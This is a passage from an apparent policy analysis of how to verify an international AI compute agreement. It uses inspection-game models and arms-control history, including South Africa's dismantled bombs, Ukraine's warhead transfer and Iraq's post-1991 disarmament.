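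Inspectors must also detect a cheating country before it catches up with the leader. The number of chips keeps growing during the pause, so the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the beginning to 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors would then have to work more than twice as intensively to achieve the same 32 per cent, and after about 19 months the cost would exceed what the countries gain by cooperating. Inspectors have even less time when the rivals are closely matched. A country with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind in capability, could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause.

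Gan describes the payoffs as illustrative, so the 19-month figure is not a forecast. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the start and overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

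*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simpler model of two rival blocs and compares agreements by how much each would increase the first defector's chance of winning the race. If an agreement only verifies compliance, a state can suddenly abandon it. But if other states would find out almost immediately, the defector might have only hours to complete a decisive move. An agreement that greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe would also be more stable, because a defector would have more to lose.

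All of this assumes that a state would gain by cheating successfully. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes this for superintelligence. It argues that developing superintelligence would probably cause conflict with other powers, so no state would want to do it if it had even limited trust that others were not. In that case g would be negative, and modest inspections would be enough to reassure everyone. But a government that believed superintelligence would bring it lasting dominance would have a reason to cheat, even if it was mistaken.

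### What inspectors might learn

Rivals seldom inspect one another thoroughly, even though doing so should save them a great deal of money if better inspection makes cheating pointless. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is that inspectors would learn more than whether the other side is complying. An inspector looking for banned weapons at a military base may also learn how to attack the base. An inspection must therefore reveal enough to reassure the inspecting side without making the inspected side unsafe.

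In this model, one state decides in each period whether to arm secretly, and another tries to detect it. A deal saves both states the cost of an arms race or a war, and the inspecting state can use some of its saving to reward compliance. The possible loss of this reward deters cheating. The deal works if the loss, multiplied by the chance of detection, is at least as large as the expected benefit of arming minus its cost.

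Suppose an attempt to arm costs 0.2, has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, and would be worth 10 if it succeeded. The temptation is then 10% × 10 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the deal offers a reward of 2, cheating must be discovered at least 40 per cent of the time to deter it. The 10 per cent of attempts that succeed would reveal the cheating, so the inspecting state must detect at least a third of the failed attempts (ignoring any discount for future rewards).

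If spies and satellites can achieve 33 per cent detection, the two states can agree without inspections. If spies and satellites achieve only 20 per cent, the arming state has to let inspectors in. If it can safely allow enough access for 50 per cent detection, any level between 33 and 50 per cent would satisfy both sides. But if allowing enough access for more than 25 per cent detection would endanger it, the two states cannot reach a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

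The required detection rate rises quickly if arming becomes easier. If the chance of success in each period doubled to 20 per cent, the inspecting state would have to detect almost 88 per cent of failed attempts. Coe and Vaynman also note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because one hidden weapon would matter less. Similarly, MIRI's near-total stop to AI development would need closer inspection than Plan A's supervised growth.

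If inspections posed no risk to secrets, Coe and Vaynman's model would allow a deal however strong the temptation to cheat, because inspectors could go everywhere without leaving either side weaker than with no deal. This assumes that the cost of inspection is negligible compared with that of an arms race. A version in their online appendix, where each state can both arm and inspect, gives similar results to the main model. Gan's model includes the cost of monitoring but not the risk to secrets. An AI agreement would face both problems, so each model probably makes a deal look easier than it would be.

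### Evidence from past negotiations

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. The ships took years to build, usually in the open, and British naval officials expected to hear about any new battleship fairly soon. Governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but did not agree on any. These limits would have required inspectors, because aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production and conscription could quickly turn workers into soldiers. Britain objected to inspections, partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

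Inspections of this kind could work. After the First World War, the Allies closely supervised Germany, and both Britain and France thought the supervision was effective. A defeated country could not keep inspectors out to protect its secrets. But when the Allies withdrew the supervision in the 1920s, British officials worried about whether they could still see what Germany was doing. Coercion can make a holder accept inspections that no free government would allow, but the coercing power has to keep up the pressure.

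In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear forces. Similar talks, SALT I, succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute this success to improved satellites, which let each side monitor the other's missiles without entering the country. Satellites were much less effective at monitoring the intermediate-range missiles that the two governments wanted to eliminate in the 1980s, because mobile launchers could move at night. The United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms.

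The two governments settled on a narrower arrangement in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in 1987. It allowed intrusive inspections but gave access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the building was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged that the system would detect enough of them.

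Coe and Vaynman also discuss Iraq, where the United States wanted inspectors in Saddam Hussein's palaces while helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. They argue that thorough inspections were possible, and cite as evidence that American investigators later searched the country at modest cost. But those investigators worked in an occupied country after its government had fallen, so their search does not show that an Iraqi government still in power could have safely admitted such inspectors.

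The three arms races in the study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so they are important cases, but they may not be typical. Officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons may also use secrecy as an excuse. The Soviet leadership changed between the two rounds of missile talks, so the new inspection method may deserve only part of the credit. Still, the evidence shows that officials in very different periods worried about inspectors' access and often preferred limits they could check from outside.

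Under the nuclear agreement between Iran and the United States, inspectors could likewise monitor civilian reactors and enrichment plants closely, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement that covered commercial data centres and exempted military ones might be easier to sign for the same reason, but a signatory could then cheat by putting forbidden chips in its military data centres.

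### Technology with civilian uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 weapon technologies to explain why civilian uses prevent some arms-control agreements but not others. It considers how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

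| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: few technical barriers to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little intrusive inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

They call the last combination a "dead zone", and AI chips are quite close to it. An inspector can tell an AI chip from an ordinary processor, but a rack training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. Banks, hospitals, laboratories and armies may all use the same kind of hardware, sometimes in the same building.

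This classification considers only the effect of technology, not politics, so it does not prove that an AI agreement is impossible. Technology can also change. Inference-only chips would make permitted use easier to recognise, and keeping military work in separate buildings would limit what inspectors could learn about it from commercial ones.

### Why better monitoring may not help

Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, applies both theories to AI training in his War on the Rocks essay. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any large training run in advance and allow monitoring of it. Both countries could still develop whatever they liked, and would give up only the chance to surprise each other. They might accept this if neither expected a short lead to last.

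Daley places AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology. A large training cluster is an industrial site that uses a conspicuous amount of power. But to check how much training it has done, a monitor may have to examine its inventory, network traffic and workload. That inspection could reveal how fast the country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites work for the intelligence services.

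He expects this to create a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides. Its rival becomes less certain about compliance, and the agreement's opponents in the rival country use this uncertainty to demand more access. More access increases the first government's fear of spying. Better AI tools could make an agreement harder to reach, because although they might find more violations in the same data, they would also extract more secrets from it, including from records an inspector had stored years earlier.

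The demands for more access need not be dishonest. Daley takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country can muffle an underground nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. How well this works depends on the rock, the construction and the other traces the test leaves. Opponents of a test ban chose assumptions that made evasion look easy, while supporters emphasised its difficulty. Better seismographs could narrow the disagreement, but politicians still had to decide how much risk to accept.

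Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what left the building. Researchers have reduced the leakage of information in six limited verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that this could work for large AI clusters against a hostile state. He also wants scientists from both sides to test the tools together before negotiators take firm positions. An international group spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban.

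The missile factory sensor of the 1980s partly answers his pessimism, because it gave each side enough assurance while exposing less. But the sensor only had to recognise a type of missile. A forbidden training run has no physical shape to measure, so proposals to check for one tend to involve records, network data and recomputation.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident. It proposes that inspectors work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware, much as inspectors do at banks and nuclear power plants. This might well make a secret training run at those sites extremely difficult. But bank inspectors normally work for the bank's own government, while an American laboratory might have to admit inspectors who report to Beijing. The proposal explains how to achieve transparency more than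 how to make it safe for the country being inspected.

*Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book by Jane Vaynman, one of the two scholars behind the secrecy argument, finds that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network.

### Incapacity or intent

An inspection game treats every violation as a choice. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. In their view, most violations happen because the rules are ambiguous, because governments lack the money, skills or authority to carry them out, or because the necessary changes take time. They recommended clearer rules, regular reporting, technical help and discussion instead of harsh penalties, which they thought governments would rarely use. Political scientists call this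 the managerial school.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance looks high because states mostly sign agreements to do what they would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement usually gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger penalties. Their view is known as the enforcement school.

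In the inspection game, the enforcement school expects the gain from cheating (g) to rise as a holder gives up more, so the chance of detection (p) or the loss if caught (L) must rise too. The managerial school would say that raising p or L often fails to address the cause of noncompliance. For example, a company that has lost its records cannot produce a correct list of its chips, however large the fine.

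The two schools make different predictions about surrender:

| | Voluntary surrender | Coerced surrender |
|---|---|---|
| **Managerial school** | Mostly honest mistakes and delays, which decline with help and experience | The same mistakes, perhaps more of them if deadlines are short; harsh penalties may lead holders to conceal them |
| **Enforcement school** | Good compliance if the holder gives up little that it wanted; cheating if it gives up a lot and faces no penalty | Compliance as long as detection and punishment are likely; cheating when the pressure eases |

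Inspectors could look for signs that distinguish honest errors from concealment. Honest errors should go in both directions, so a careless company would list some chips twice and forget others. They should also affect old and new hardware alike. If nearly all the errors left chips out, and the missing ones were the newest and most powerful, concealment would be a better explanation. Honest error would be more likely if the mistakes disappeared after someone helped the company with its records, and concealment more likely if they disappeared only after someone threatened to prosecute.

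Both schools probably describe some holders correctly. Roberts concluded that many states had complied with arms-control agreements but some had signed intending to cheat, and that willing and unwilling states presented very different problems. An AI regime would leave plenty of room for honest confusion, for instance over whether a project counts as safety or capabilities research, and a dishonest company could claim the same confusion as an excuse.

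The managerial approach is riskier when a single violation could do great harm. Helping a government improve its records over several years is sensible if the missing chips are scattered through universities, but reckless if they are together in a secret data centre.

### Who ends up in each group

The enforcement school's argument also affects how to read the historical record. Suppose a country asks 100 companies to keep no more than 1,000 AI chips each. Ninety agree because they already own fewer and do not want more. The other ten refuse. All ninety companies that agreed then comply, even though no company has given up any chips.

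The government then compels the remaining ten companies to surrender their surplus, and five of them hide some of it. Compliance is 100 per cent among the volunteers and 50 per cent among the coerced companies. The difference does not show that coercion causes cheating, because only the coerced companies stood to lose anything by complying. The coercive policy also collected all the surrendered chips.

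This is a selection effect, because the groups differed before anyone chose a policy for them. Governments also tend to threaten holders they already distrust, which makes coerced groups look worse. They tend to pick targets too weak to resist, which may make coercion look more effective than it would be against a great power. Historians may also miss threats that work immediately, since these can leave little public trace, while closely studying failures that lead to years of sanctions or a war.

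To compare these cases fairly, we therefore have to consider what each holder gave up and what it would otherwise have done. If a small country kept a promise not to train frontier models, we would learn little about whether the United States or China would keep the same one.

### Whether compliance ends the threat

A holder under threat also has to believe that the threat will stop if it complies. The coercing government may promise this sincerely, but it could want something else later, or a new leader could take over. Once the holder has disarmed, it has less power to enforce the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

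Suppose a holder values keeping an item at 1 and being attacked at −4. If it expects a 50 per cent chance of attack after refusing to surrender the item, refusal is worth 1 − (0.5 × 4) = −1 on average. Surrender would be worth 0 if it made the holder completely safe from attack, so the holder would then do better to comply.

Now suppose it thinks there would still be a 25 per cent chance of attack after surrender, and that it would lose 6 in such an attack because it could no longer defend itself. Complying is then worth −1.5, so it does better to refuse. A harsher threat would not necessarily change its mind. If it thought surrender would reduce the chance of attack only from 50 to 35 per cent, it would still do better to refuse however much the coercing government scaled up the damage, because its losses after surrender would grow too.

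This gives a coerced holder a reason to cheat even if it has no further plans for the item. It may keep a reserve in case the threats continue. A hidden copy of model weights would be a particularly practical reserve because it costs almost nothing to store, though the holder would need chips to use it. A holder may also refuse to admit past violations if it expects a confession to bring more punishment, as Iraq's government did in the 1990s.

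Holders who bargain can face the same problem, because the other party may not deliver what it promised. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security promises that Russia later broke. Exchanging concessions in stages can help, with each side doing a little before the other does more. This is easier with chips than with weights, because a holder can surrender a tenth of its chips at a time but cannot usefully surrender a tenth of a model.

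A holder that volunteers without being threatened does not have to worry about whether threats will end, though it may still fear that rivals will exploit its restraint. According to the theory, then, compliance is least likely from a coerced holder that values its chips or weights highly, can hide them easily and expects no relief. Larger penalties would address only part of this problem. The coercing government would also have to make its own promises more believable, for example by lifting some sanctions at each stage, or by sealing the chips instead of shredding them so that the holder could take them back if the threats continued.

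## Nuclear weapons given up by choice and by bargain in South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa and Ukraine both gave up nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, although no other state was openly threatening to attack them for keeping the weapons. South Africa had built a few bombs, which it took apart in secret, and only later told the world and invited inspectors in. Ukraine had inherited thousands of Soviet warheads, which it sent to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel, debt relief and promises about its security.

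### Six bombs and part of a seventh

South Africa's programme grew out of an interest in using nuclear explosions for mining. In 1974 the prime minister redirected the work towards a small nuclear deterrent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, later compiled a history from official documents and interviews. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa finished its first device in November 1979 and kept it for a possible underground test. Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, completed five deliverable bombs between 1982 and 1989. It also had the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh device when the government stopped production in November 1989.

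In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020), Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in the inspections, describes why the government lost interest in the bombs. By the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, a ceasefire had taken effect in the war in Angola, trade sanctions and an arms embargo were hurting the country, and apartheid seemed close to collapse. The bombs had also been a disappointment. In about 1982 a dummy test exposed a serious safety fault, and engineers spent years correcting it while the war went badly. The government had planned to use the bombs mainly for political pressure, by revealing them to the United States and, if necessary, exploding one underground. The armed forces did not object when de Klerk ended the programme.

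South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons voluntarily, though sanctions over apartheid were another reason for the government to improve its standing abroad. The government also gave up little that it still wanted. States that volunteer to disarm are more likely to be in this position and have less reason to cheat, so South Africa's good compliance is less surprising.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk orders the dismantling of the bombs |
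| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 6 September 1991 | Armscor returns the last of the bomb uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation |
| 16 September 1991 | An inspection agreement with the IAEA takes effect |
| 30 October 1991 | South Africa declares its nuclear material |
| 17–23 March 1993 | De Klerk orders the destruction of the programme's documents, and officials carry it out |
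| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the bombs |

The 1991 agreement required South Africa to list its nuclear material but not to explain what it had used the material for. The list included a large stock of highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, and foreign observers correctly guessed where it had come from. The government stayed silent for another 17 months. The head of the Atomic Energy Corporation later said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Officials finished destroying most of the secret documents the day before de Klerk disclosed the weapons program.

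### Balancing the uranium

In 1991 the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether South Africa's declaration was complete, and that November it appointed a team of senior inspectors. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) is the inspectors' own account. Kelley cites it for the finding that the uranium was generally consistent with South Africa's declaration, which the team reached only after working through the figures at length.

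The main tool was a material balance. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that must be concentrated to make a simple bomb. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted waste. This doesn't change the total amount of uranium-235, so the amount going in should equal the amount in the product, waste and any losses. If the books show less coming out than went in, the operator may have hidden some of the product, or somebody may have measured the waste badly.

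Small errors in the figures for a plant's waste can make a worrying amount of uranium appear to be missing. Suppose a plant declares that it made 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent from about 115 tonnes of natural uranium, leaving waste that contains 0.40 per cent uranium-235. If the waste really contained 0.38 per cent, about 23 kilograms of uranium-235 would be unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough to make a bomb.

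In September 1992 the team reported no evidence that South Africa had left out any facilities or material. But the uranium-235 accounts did not balance at the pilot plant, which had made the bomb uranium, or at a larger plant designed to make reactor fuel. The report mentioned no sign of a weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

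Over the following year, members of the team returned four times. They questioned officials and reviewed records of particular operating periods and shutdowns, dating back to the pilot plant's start-up. The explanations substantially reduced the gap at that plant, and the team judged that the normal uncertainty in old records could account for the rest.

The inspectors also worked out how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced. They examined many thousands of operating records and took copies of several thousand, along with some of the originals. Technical reports written while the plant was operating described chemical losses, specific to its gas mixture and construction materials, that had reduced its output. The team concluded that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared amount.

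This second calculation was valuable because it put an upper limit on how much the plant could have made in secret and did not depend on accurate measurements of the waste. It still relied on the operator's own records. Those would have been difficult but not impossible to forge, because years of invented daily entries would have had to agree with one another and with the chemistry of an unusual plant. The IAEA gave the larger plant lower priority and had not resolved its discrepancy by September 1993.

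An inspector trying to reconstruct how an AI company used its chips in past years would likewise depend on logs the company kept for its own reasons, long before anyone planned to inspect them.

### Inspecting bombs that no longer existed

Two IAEA inspectors happened to be in South Africa when de Klerk made his speech, and they visited some of the main weapons sites the next day. Larger teams came in April, June and August 1993. They started with the uranium, which the Atomic Energy Corporation had supplied and Armscor had made into bombs. This meant the inspectors could compare the two organisations' records, which indicated that Armscor had returned all the highly enriched uranium it had received for weapons before the inspection agreement took effect.

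The other parts were harder to trace. Armscor had kept a log book of how it built each completed bomb, and the workers who took apart the deliverable bombs had written brief lists of what they removed. The inspectors compared these records, then checked the identification numbers on the parts that survived. Everything they could check agreed. But South African officials told them that nobody had recorded the dismantling of non-nuclear parts from the first device or from the experimental models. Nor had anyone recorded transfers of natural and depleted uranium to the programme, because both organisations regarded it as ordinary metal. Gaps like these look suspicious to an inspector, but they are easy to understand if the people running the programme never expected an audit.

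South Africa let inspectors visit every site they asked for, including some it had not listed. One was an abandoned coal mine where the military had temporarily stored the first device. Inspectors also watched workers make two underground test shafts unusable with sand and reinforced concrete.

The teams interviewed the programme's leading staff, but most inspectors could not discuss bomb designs, because the IAEA must not teach its employees how to make weapons. Kelley was the only employee with the necessary clearance, so he conducted the interviews about designs. Many of his colleagues had come from inspections in Iraq and expected the staff to lie. He recalls that the tension lasted only a day or two.

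South Africa would not identify its foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions, or answer questions about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, considers both limits reasonable and says they did not prevent the team from reaching a conclusion. But the ban on questions about suppliers left some facts undisclosed. In 1993 the former bomb factory was making magnets of a size and strength used in uranium-enrichment centrifuges. By Kelley's account, this work may have helped the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who supplied nuclear technology to Libya and Iran.

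The task was harder because the bombs and documents had been destroyed, so the inspectors had to rely on indirect evidence. Kelley's first lesson from the case is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. Yet his own team recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining drawings, photographs and parts that revealed the bombs' dimensions, and keep the archive for only three more months in case of further questions. Anything that helped an inspector understand a bomb might also help somebody build one. This conflict would be extreme for model weights, since a copy kept as evidence of what a developer had deleted would be a working model.

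### Living with the remaining doubt

The IAEA reported that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of bomb uranium was consistent with South Africa's declaration, and that inspectors had found no sign that any sensitive parts still existed. According to South African History Online, the IAEA confirmed in August 1994 that the six bombs and the unfinished seventh had been dismantled.

The remaining work took much longer. The agency first formally concluded in 2010 that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use or otherwise adequately accounted for. Analysts finished examining some of the uranium waste only in 2012.

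The African National Congress, then the main opposition movement, welcomed the disclosure but was suspicious of de Klerk's announcement and kept asking questions, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group. It had good reason to be careful, because the government that vouched for the declaration had recently hidden the whole programme.

Governments could accept the doubt partly because the unexplained quantities were small compared with the measurement uncertainty, and partly because South Africa had a standing policy of letting the IAEA visit any site connected with the programme. The IAEA also let South Africa keep hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium under inspection, some of which it used to produce medical isotopes. Because South Africa could hold that much openly, it had little reason to hide a few kilograms more.

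The IAEA's success is good evidence that inspectors can clear an honest holder, even one that has destroyed much of the evidence. The case also shows how guilty such a holder can look. South Africa's accounts failed to balance at first, some of its records were missing, and inspectors unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at an explosives firing site. They traced the uranium to contamination from a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium. A harsher inspectorate might have taken each of these problems as proof of cheating.

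But nobody has found evidence that South Africa kept a reserve, so we cannot use the case to judge how likely the inspectors were to find one. The closest thing to a test came before the speech, when inspectors spent over a year in South Africa while it was hiding its past weapons programme, and their 1992 report did not mention the programme. It was not a fair test, because the treaty did not require South Africa to disclose that past. Researchers can no longer check the inspectors' daily work in detail, because the IAEA lost most of its files from the visits and destroyed some of those it later found.

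### Who controlled the warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads for long-range missiles and bombers were in Ukraine, along with a few thousand tactical warheads for battlefield use. The 130 SS-19 missiles, with six warheads each, and 46 SS-24s, with ten each, accounted for 1,240 of the strategic warheads. Nearly all the others were for bombers.

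Moscow kept the codes needed to launch the missiles, so Ukraine could not launch them itself. Under an agreement among the former Soviet republics, Russia's president was supposed to obtain Ukraine's consent before using nuclear weapons, which gave Ukraine a formal veto. In 1992 Ukraine took over the administration of the strategic forces on its territory. This strengthened its physical control of the weapons, but it still depended on Russia to maintain the warheads.

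Each government therefore had something the other needed. Russia wanted the warheads back and could not easily take them by force. Ukraine could keep them, but without codes or maintenance they would become less useful and more dangerous each year.

### Counting the warheads out

Ukraine's tactical warheads left first, by rail. In March 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk stopped the shipments because he had no assurance that Russia was destroying the warheads instead of adding them to its own arsenal. Shipments resumed after Russia agreed to let Ukrainian observers watch the dismantling, and ended in May.

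That month, in the Lisbon Protocol, Ukraine promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Its parliament then spent more than two years arguing over the terms. Members wanted payment for the uranium in the warheads, including warheads that had already left the country, help with the cost of destroying missiles and silos, and stronger guarantees against Russia. In November 1993 parliament approved the START I arms-reduction treaty, but with so many conditions that Ukraine would have kept more than half of the strategic warheads for the time being.

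Ukraine, Russia and the United States settled most of this in January 1994. Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia for dismantling, and in return Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. Russia also agreed to write off some of Ukraine's energy debts as payment for the tactical warheads, and the United States would provide money. In the first stage, which was to last ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads and Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Trains began carrying the warheads to Russia in March, and the last warheads had left by June 1996.

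Russia could check the warheads that arrived from Ukraine because the Soviet Union had made them in Russia and kept the records there. Russian specialists knew how to examine a warhead and had an inventory from before the surrender, which Ukraine did not control. If Ukraine had kept a warhead, it would have been on the inventory but missing from the delivery. Inspectors in South Africa had no such inventory, so they had to use the country's own records to work out how much uranium it had made. For AI chips, manufacturers' sales records could serve the same purpose as Russia's inventory.

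This check reassured Russia more than anyone else. American inspectors under START I counted missiles, silos and bombers and monitored their elimination, but they did not count warheads as Russia dismantled them. Kelley notes that there was no systematic international verification in Ukraine, or in Belarus and Kazakhstan, which also gave up Soviet weapons. If Russia's inventory had been wrong, or Russia had wanted to conceal a loss, other governments would have had to find out through intelligence.

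Unlike South Africa, Ukraine was bargaining, and it stopped trains, attached conditions and asked for more money in public. Open refusal is easier to deal with than concealment, even if it looks like bad faith, because the other side knows what is missing and can offer something for it. There is no good evidence that Ukraine tried to keep any warheads secretly. It would have gained little from a warhead it could neither arm nor maintain, and Russia would probably have noticed the loss. Ukraine's case is therefore weak evidence of how a holder would behave if it had a usable item and a chance of hiding it.

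### Whether Ukraine could have kept usable weapons

In the summer of 1993, John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, because Russia might one day attack and no Western state would guarantee Ukraine's safety. Steven Miller replied in the same journal that trying to keep the weapons would bring Ukraine more danger than protection, not least by provoking Russia before Ukraine had a working nuclear force.

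Those who doubt that Ukraine could have kept usable weapons point out that it lacked the launch codes and the necessary industry. It had no plants for enriching uranium or making warheads. Its long-range missiles were built to reach the United States and were badly suited to nearby targets in Russia. Even if Ukrainian engineers had bypassed the locks, the warheads would have needed regular servicing, and the economy was collapsing.

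Ukraine, however, had built the SS-24 missile in Dnipropetrovsk and had excellent missile engineers and nuclear physicists. It also held the warheads for several years. With enough time, its engineers might have replaced the control systems or recovered the nuclear material and made simpler bombs. The historian Mariana Budjeryn, in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), takes these abilities seriously but stresses how much money and foreign support Ukraine would have risked by using them.

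The second view seems more convincing about what was technically possible, and the first about what Ukraine could have managed in 1993. Ukraine gave up an option to build a deterrent more than a deterrent it already had. Its neighbours must have valued that option highly, since they compensated Ukraine for it, but Ukraine lost less by surrendering it than it would have by surrendering a force it could have used the next day.

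### The promises made in Budapest

On 5 December 1994, the day Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use force or economic coercion against it, and to consult if questions arose about these promises. They also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffered or was threatened with aggression involving nuclear weapons. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking these promises, and American negotiators insisted on calling them "assurances" because "guarantee" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine.

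Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. After the first attack, Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, and Russia refused to take part. Its foreign minister later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but the text promises more than that. The Security Council could not act against Russia because Russia has a veto.

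Many Ukrainians have concluded that their country should have kept the weapons, but the invasions do not prove this. If Ukraine had tried to keep them, Russia might have attacked in the 1990s to stop it from gaining control of the warheads, and Western governments might have withheld money and recognition. Ukraine got its fuel and debt relief, and nearly twenty years passed between the memorandum and the first invasion. Still, if Ukraine had eventually built a working deterrent, Russia would have had to consider it before invading, and nobody can show that Russia would have attacked anyway.

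The commitment problem affected only some of the terms. Russia delivered the fuel over the same few years that Ukraine gave up the warheads, so each side could stop if the other did. But Russia's promise to respect the border had to last indefinitely, and by 2014 Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold. A government asked to surrender AI chips for security promises would have good reason to want part of what it receives to be something the other side can't later take back.

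Russia was also an unusually poor guarantor because it wanted Ukrainian territory for itself. The United States and Britain had no such aim and did not attack Ukraine, but they had not promised to fight for it either. A holder that wants stronger protection would have to ask for a commitment to defend it, which the states demanding its weapons may be unwilling to give.

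## Disarmament imposed by force in Iraq and Iran

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991, the victors required Iraq to give up its most dangerous weapons. Inspectors spent much of the next twelve years looking for weapons that Iraq had mostly destroyed in the first few months. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025, they badly damaged the equipment, and the IAEA lost track of the enriched uranium.

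### The terms of the ceasefire

UN Security Council Resolution 687 (1991) required Iraq to give up its entire chemical and biological arsenal for destruction, along with any ballistic missile that could fly more than 150 kilometres. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had and where. It also had to declare its nuclear material and give up anything usable in a bomb. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the IAEA handled the nuclear one.

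Inspectors would start from Iraq's declarations, but UNSCOM could also choose other sites to inspect. Iraq had no veto, unlike the United States and China under MIRI's draft treaty. In August 1991, the UN Security Council demanded full disclosure and unrestricted access in a further resolution. In October, it added long-term monitoring in Resolution 715 and confirmed UNSCOM's right to choose extra sites and fly over Iraq. Iraq did not accept the monitoring until November 1993.

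In return, the embargo on Iraqi oil would end once the UN Security Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. But the United States could veto that decision, and President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want to lift sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power. Iraq's leaders therefore had reason to doubt from the start that disarming would end the embargo.

The war alone had not disarmed Iraq, largely because the coalition did not know what to bomb. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the US Air Force, the target list at the start of the war contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than 20.

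### False declarations and secret destruction

In April 1991 Iraq declared a large stock of chemical weapons and about 50 long-range missiles. It denied having a biological weapons programme and concealed its efforts to enrich uranium. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over the heads of nuclear inspectors who were chasing a convoy carrying calutrons, large machines that separate uranium isotopes. In September another team found documents about the bomb programme and refused to give them back, so Iraqi guards kept the team in a Baghdad car park for four days.

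Meanwhile, Iraqi officials had secretly begun destroying undeclared weapons. During the summer of 1991 they blew up missiles and chemical munitions and disposed of biological agents, without the international supervision the resolution required. In March 1992 they told UNSCOM about the missiles and chemical weapons, but not the biological ones.

Iraq had kept few adequate records of the weapons it destroyed. An inspector who saw a pile of fragments in the desert could not easily tell whether it came from 80 missiles or 60, and a government that had already lied could not expect inspectors to accept its own count. South Africa had also destroyed weapons and documents, but it still had years of operating records.

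### Rebuilding the accounts

Missiles were the easiest weapons to account for because Iraq had bought them from the Soviet Union, which knew how many Scud-B missiles it had delivered. Iraq explained what had happened to each of the 819:

| Iraq's account of its imported Scud-B missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 |
| Used in tests | 69 |
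| Fired in the 1991 Gulf War | 93 |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM supervision | 48 |
| Destroyed secretly by Iraq | 85 |
| **Total** | **819** |

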